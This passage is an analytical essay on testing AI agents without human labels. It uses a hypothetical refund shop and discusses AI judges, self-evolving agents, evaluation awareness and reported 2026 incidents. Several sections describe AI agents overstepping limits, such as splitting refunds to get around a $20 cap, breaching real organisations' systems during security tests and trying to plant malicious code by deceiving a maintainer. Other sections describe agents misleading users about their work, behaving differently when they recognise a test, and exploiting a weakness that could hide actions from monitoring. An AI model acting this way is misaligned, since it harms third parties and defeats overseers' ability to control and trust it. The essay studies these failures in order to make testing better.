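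Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their AI grader scored 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians, while the physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues. The grader also did worst on applying evidence, at 0.848. The researchers don't claim it is better than physicians on such questions, because the physicians disagree about the right verdict. All the graded responses came from one model, so the grader might do better or worse on another model's answers.

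In *EuroExec*, an AI judge's rankings also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models. Experts gave the best model 4.14 out of 5 and the worst 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to this exaggeration. Stretching every gap equally wouldn't change a ranking, so the judge may have favoured the stronger models more consistently than any one expert did. A developer could use such a judge to decide which model is better, but not to measure how much better it is.

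An AI judge that agrees closely with experts can also mislead when the model it grades is better than the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong on the other 20. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 of the other 20, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. B is better, with 95 correct answers to A's 85. But the judge marks an answer correct only if it matches its own, so it gives A 95 and B 85.

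Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that on yes-or-no questions this reversal always happens if the models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet that condition. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B to rank ten leading models on a knowledge test, the order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes that label-free training will produce better judgement than people have, because a panel of clerks could likewise underrate an agent that was fairer than they were.

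### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The shop can still use an imperfect judge if it knows how often the judge is wrong. In this setting, sensitivity is the share of the agent's wrong decisions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of its correct decisions that the judge lets through. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

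true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI judge reads the 4,000 refunds that go out without approval in a month and flags 240 of them, or 6%, as errors. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%, the true error rate is

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3%

That is about 53 wrong payments. The judge catches 43 of them, and the other 197 flags are false alarms. A small change in specificity makes a large difference to the answer:

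| Judge's specificity | Corrected error rate | Wrong payments in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.3% | 53 |
| 96% | 2.6% | 105 |

If specificity were 94%, false alarms alone would account for all 240 flags. The shop therefore needs a very precise measure of specificity, so people have to mark a large sample of correct payments. Marking about 1,800 would measure specificity to within one percentage point (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01²), but the true error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 2.6%. If the clerks instead marked 1,800 random payments without using the AI judge, they could measure an error rate of 1.3% to within about half a point.

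Sensitivity matters less in this case. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 1.8%. But sensitivity is harder to measure, because the clerks would have to read about 7,500 payments to find 100 wrong ones. Instead, the shop could plant mistakes, as it might to test its clerks.

An AI judge is more useful when failures are common. Lee and colleagues show that the correction saves the most human work when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is accurate. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval ten points wide. An interval that wide might help a developer compare two early models, but it wouldn't help the shop tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one. On Chatbot Arena, a set of chat comparisons, none of seven AI judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based directly on the same human labels. On an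 easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough to do so.

The shop would also need to measure the judge's errors separately for the label-trained and label-free agents, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any mistake. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a comparison favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

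### Waiting for the outcome

The shop could avoid some of these problems by judging answers by what happens later. A courier may trace a parcel, a bank may uphold a dispute, or a customer may order again. These outcomes can show that a pleasant answer was bad advice. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

But the shop sees only what followed the decision it made. If the agent refuses an honest customer and she leaves, the shop can't tell her from a fraudster who gave up. The shop could pay a random one in 20 of the small claims the agent would otherwise refuse, and see what those customers do next. This would cost money, and the shop would still have to wait months for repeat orders.

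People also have to decide which outcomes count. Judging by repeat orders favours a lenient agent, and judging by refund costs favours a strict one, so neither measure determines what is fair on day 34. In medicine, a patient's recovery is a better standard than a checklist for responses, but measuring recovery requires a clinical study. Zhao and colleagues state that their benchmark results do not establish clinical effectiveness.

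### How much human judgement is left

All of these standards depend on human judgement. Even an AI judge needs people to write its criteria and measure its mistakes, although developers often skip the second step. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the AI judge's verdict as the truth or correct it by rule of thumb.

Some studies of AI judges also have little or no human checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had expert scores for only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), no person audited any scoring decisions, although some results use datasets that already had labels.

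The more practical question is how much human work an AI judge can save. Dorner and colleagues consider methods that combine a few human labels with any number of AI verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the truth, these methods can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. When the AI judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half the human work. The refund agent in the example is right almost 99% of the time and its judge about 95%, so this limit applies. The actual saving would be much smaller, because ρ² is only about 0.13. In step 6 of the trial, the clerks mark 400 random payments a month. With help from the AI judge, they could get the same precision from about 350.

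This takes little work. At three minutes a payment for each of two clerks, 400 payments take 40 hours a month. A shop with 4 million payments would need to check about as many for the same margin of error, so the human work per decision becomes very small as the business grows. However, the shop would need a separate sample for each kind of request it wanted to assess, and far more cases to rule out rare disasters.

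The clerks' mistakes are a harder problem than the cost of their time. If they wrongly mark 3% of good decisions as errors, a perfect agent will appear to have a 3% error rate. Correcting for this with the same formula requires the clerks' own sensitivity and specificity, and the shop has no answer key to measure them with.

Comparing two agents avoids part of the problem. If the clerks don't know which agent made each decision and make the same kinds of mistake about both, their false alarms cancel out. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the measured difference between the agents would be 77% of the true one. The label-free agent could be 1.3 percentage points worse than the other agent and appear only one point worse, so the shop should set its limit below the difference it is willing to accept.

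## Does good behaviour under test predict good behaviour without supervision?

The panel can tell the shop how often each agent makes a wrong decision. It would probably miss an agent that reaches the right decision by opening customer records it has no permission to read, although a clerk watching the agent might notice. Before the clerks stop watching, the shop needs evidence that the agent keeps to its limits and some reason to think it will keep doing so after the trial ends.

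### Completing a task and keeping to its limits

Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 old requests. The correct refund is $20 or less in 90 of them and more than $20 in the other ten, which the agent should pass to a clerk. The test counts a request as solved if the agent gets the right amount to the customer. The first agent settles the 90 and passes the other ten to a clerk, so it scores 90%. The second settles the same 90 and pays six of the larger refunds in instalments of $20, so it scores 96% even though it broke the shop's rule six times.

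The second agent scores higher because it broke the rule. If the shop used this score as a reward, reinforcement learning would push the first agent towards doing the same. The shop could instead mark a request as failed whenever an agent broke a rule, which would bring the second agent's score back to 90%. But that works only if somebody thought to write the rule down and the breach shows up in the shop's logs.

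Longer tasks make the problem worse. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of overstepping at each step, and the steps are independent, it will overstep in about 1% of ten-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks. A test made of short tasks could make such an agent look safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained for long-running work. Limited use inside the company revealed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI says that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions, and that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour.

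### Agents that improve themselves

An agent can also become less safe even when nobody rewards it for breaking rules. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves by training their own model, storing lessons from past work, building or collecting tools, or rearranging the steps of their work.

Shao and colleagues began with models trained by the Absolute Zero method, in which a model learns from programming puzzles it creates itself. All of these models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually over 200 steps. They also observed that safety can fall even when the self-made training data contains nothing openly harmful.

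The Absolute Zero models started from pretrained models that had not been through a commercial assistant's safety training, so they provide little evidence of how much safety a finished assistant would lose. Another experiment is more relevant because its agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) before self-training. The agent operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen from its own recent failures. After self-training, it carried out the harmful instructions and clicked on the phishing sites.

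An agent can start to refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its underlying model. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters, work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies included in its instructions. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's SWE-bench score alone would not have shown this change. The experiment only compared having the strategies with having none, so it doesn't establish whether their content caused the change or whether any long set of coding notes would have had the same effect.

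In the experiment closest to the refund shop, Shao and colleagues studied habits that had earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each giving the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Across seven leading models, an average of 71.8% of responses went against the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the agent had no stored record. In one case, a medical agent had a record of reassuring patients, so it told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

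The researchers wrote these histories themselves and made the bad habit look successful, so the 71.8% measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often an agent would acquire one at work. A second experiment gives limited evidence on that question. A simulated service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs record that shortly before this, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

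One customer could do the same to the shop's agent between two monthly audits. The refund trial froze the model, its instructions and its tools, but it would also have to freeze the agent's memory, because otherwise the shop would run a different agent from the one it tested.

Changing how an agent works can also remove a safeguard. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve coding problems. The winning procedure looked harmless: the model wrote three answers, and a further step combined them into one. But refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the last step tended to prefer a detailed answer. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

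0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the observed 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck because three attempts by one model aren't really independent. Still, the calculation shows how a sensible method for getting better code can also bypass a refusal.

The researchers tried simple remedies. They told agents to treat stored memories as references rather than rules, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step.

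| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding lessons | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored coding lessons | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Stored feedback on past actions | Responses against users' or owners' interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Three answers combined | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
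| Three answers combined | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Each remedy helped, but recovered less than two-fifths of what the agent had lost. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These were simple remedies, mostly a sentence or two of instructions, so they are weak evidence about what a serious effort could achieve. Chen and colleagues' later work on Claude Opus 4.8, described earlier, recovered much more by training directly against measured failures.

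Agents also handled tools unsafely. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When the researchers showed six models outside software with malicious code hidden in it, the most cautious model rejected only 7.28% of the samples. Telling that model to assess safety first raised its rejections to 69.0%, which suggests that it had accepted malicious code at least partly because it had not checked for it. A test of whether an agent can spot malicious code when asked would not reveal that it seldom checks on its own.

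### How well models recognise a test

All of these measurements rely on an agent behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises the test, which is called evaluation awareness. The agent might behave well because it expects somebody to read the results, or badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

A simple calculation shows how much damage the first possibility could do. Let *v* be the rate at which an agent breaks its limits in real use, and *d* the share of test cases it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

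measured rate = (1 − d) × v

With *d* at 99%, a true failure rate of one in 100 shows up in the test as one in 10,000. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help much. Under the earlier rule for rare failures, 30,000 cases without a failure should rule out any rate above one in 10,000. Here only about 300 cases are informative, so they rule out rates above one in 100.

No study has found a model that behaves this perfectly under test, but models are good at recognising tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the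 newest model did best.

The choice of questions and records affects the measurement. The questions that best brought out one model's ability sometimes worked poorly on another, and the style of the model that had produced a record influenced the verdict. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so a careless choice of records could change which model seemed most aware. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems.

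In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own records. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each kind of standard test, and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. The standard tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write the answer to a file called "solution.py". This probably explains why the contrast between tests and real conversations was much sharper than the one found by Li and colleagues, who used a more varied mix of records.

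Neither result shows that models behave differently in tests. In both studies, researchers directly asked a model to judge a finished record, and a model in the middle of a task may not consider the question. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. The model reasoned about how its work would be checked in 62% to 76% of cases in tests of its conduct, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly said it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test cases and 0.018% of real conversations. A separate monitoring model also judged that these thoughts affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the tests than in simulated use.

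Some more direct evidence of an effect comes from several studies, cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness of a test and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. It may have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. So a good score on a recognisable test of conduct deserves less trust than an equally good score on an arithmetic test, where a model that knows it is being tested still has to find the answer.

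### Forecasts from real conversations

If models can recognise a test by its format, one solution is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' past conversations with one version of ChatGPT, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next version write the reply. A grading model counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers used the counts to forecast how often the new version would misbehave once released. After the release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

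The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The models also seemed to take the simulated conversations for real ones, since all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

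For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, cover only banned content. On that content, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. The predicted and actual rates were also closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

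But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not more accurate overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that they would be. Many rates had barely changed, so this assumption was hard to beat. The forecasts did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed.

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real setting, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For an earlier release, though, the method would have revealed the same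 behaviour before any user encountered it.

The shop could use this method with little extra work, because it already stores the kind of data the method needs. The method has three limits. The conversations came from a chat service where a person reads each answer, so the forecasts describe single replies and not long unsupervised tasks. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Past conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a tool that no earlier agent had.

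Agents that use tools are harder to test, because the tester has to let a new agent act to see what it would do, and acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judging model shown a real session and a simulated one side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is encouraging for developers, who have such records, but a small shop with a new refund system does not have them.

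Outsiders can make similar forecasts with less data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, summarised the tasks its staff had given the coding agent Claude Code and ran them again inside its testing software (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). This helps show whether a model suspects a test because of the task or because of the testing software. If the task itself looks odd, the model would be just as suspicious in real use, so the test may still be representative, but the result is less trustworthy if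 only the testing software arouses suspicion.

Businesses already collect a lot of usage data, such as clicks, completed tasks and returning customers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these figures show whether a system serves the business, not whether it treats users as a benchmark suggests. A shop's repeat orders, for example, wouldn't reveal that its AI agent was reading private records.

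### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In several incidents in 2026, agents overstepped on real systems during tests that mostly measured something else. Cybersecurity tests, for example, measure whether an agent can solve a hard technical problem. High scores had shown that recent models were skilled at this, but not that they would stay inside the exercise.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking such a test. According to Fortune (2026), the people who built the test thought a few of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the same conclusion, and that this appeared to have led them to cheat. They behaved like the refund agent that finds a way to settle a request it has no authority to settle.

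OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The first case dated from April, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company identified it only in July, about three months later. The models acted on the false assumption that they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

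That mistaken belief is some excuse for the model's behaviour, since Anthropic had set it the exercise of attacking the targets. But it also shows that a model can mistake the real world for a test, and harm real people because it thinks they are part of the exercise. An agent that is safe only when it knows its actions are real is therefore not safe enough to run without supervision.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but they had noticed the activity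 through general monitoring, because the test itself had no live monitoring.

The institute acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. Deception in pursuit of a goal had until recently been largely theoretical, and before the newer models, the institute had never seen it so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

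More cases came to light in the autumn. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. OpenAI paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. It also apologised for mishandling an incident involving an Australian health database, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*.

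All of this is evidence about how agents operate without direct supervision. It doesn't show whether training without human labels makes an agent more or less likely to overstep, because nobody compared agents trained with and without those labels.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also catch such faults before a model is released. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced at the end of September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to users.

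Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up easily when it met an obstacle. In tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and was more inclined to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done. As the model became more persistent, it became worse at keeping to its limits, which is the same pattern as with the two refund agents in a real product.

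The previous model had moved in the other direction. Origo notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra respected more limits overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The shop therefore can't assume that each new version will keep to its limits better than the last.

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If a model oversteps when it may suspect it is being watched, there is little reason to expect better behaviour without supervision, unless it overstepped only because it thought the situation wasn't real. But the shelved release can't show how many faults OpenAI's tests miss, because that requires comparing the forecasts with behaviour after release, as Williams and colleagues did, and this model was never released. The shop has the same problem with customers whose refunds it refuses.

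OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Separately, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

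### Few incidents, and some faulty tests

A reasonable reply is that these incidents are very few compared with the amount of work agents do. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison (2026), six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to its three incidents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

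These figures are good evidence that agents don't routinely attack strangers, but they are less useful for estimating how often an agent would overstep if it had the chance. A properly isolated run could not have reached a real organisation, so the rate among Anthropic's runs that weren't properly isolated must be higher than one in 23,500. In AISI's challenge, which allowed open internet access, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about one in five) involved unsanctioned actions, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 44 runs with the other five models involved any.

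That one in five is also a poor estimate because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in one run could account for several of the nine. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The counts of incidents are almost certainly too low as well. Anthropic had missed its first case for months. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found unsanctioned activity by OpenAI's agents on more websites, and that the behaviour was more widespread than people had believed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Satter and Seetharaman quote the company as saying that its review had so far found nothing else that matched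 the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. If both statements are accurate, they suggest one very serious case among many smaller ones. OpenAI's record of no top-level alerts is also reliable only if its monitoring missed nothing, and METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to avoid detection.

The other part of the reply is that some of the tests were faulty. Anthropic's environments should have had no connection to real systems. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond its scope. AISI and OpenAI had also switched off or relaxed protections, so the models they tested were in a form that no customer could have bought. In AISI's case, these protections were filters that block dangerous cyber activity.

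This is a strong reason not to apply the incident rates to ordinary products. But it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Two of the best-resourced AI developers and a government testing body all made mistakes in setting up agents within a few months, and a refund shop with one part-time programmer will make them too. Some of the shop's customers will also ask for things that the agent has no permitted way to provide.

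The shop could therefore deliberately include faulty conditions in its silent run. It might take real requests that no agent could settle within the rules, add a dummy route around the $20 limit that moves no real money, and log whether the agent uses it. An agent that uses the route has failed without harming any customer. If the agent doesn't use it, the shop still can't tell whether the agent respected the limit or recognised the test, so the payment system should keep enforcing the limit.
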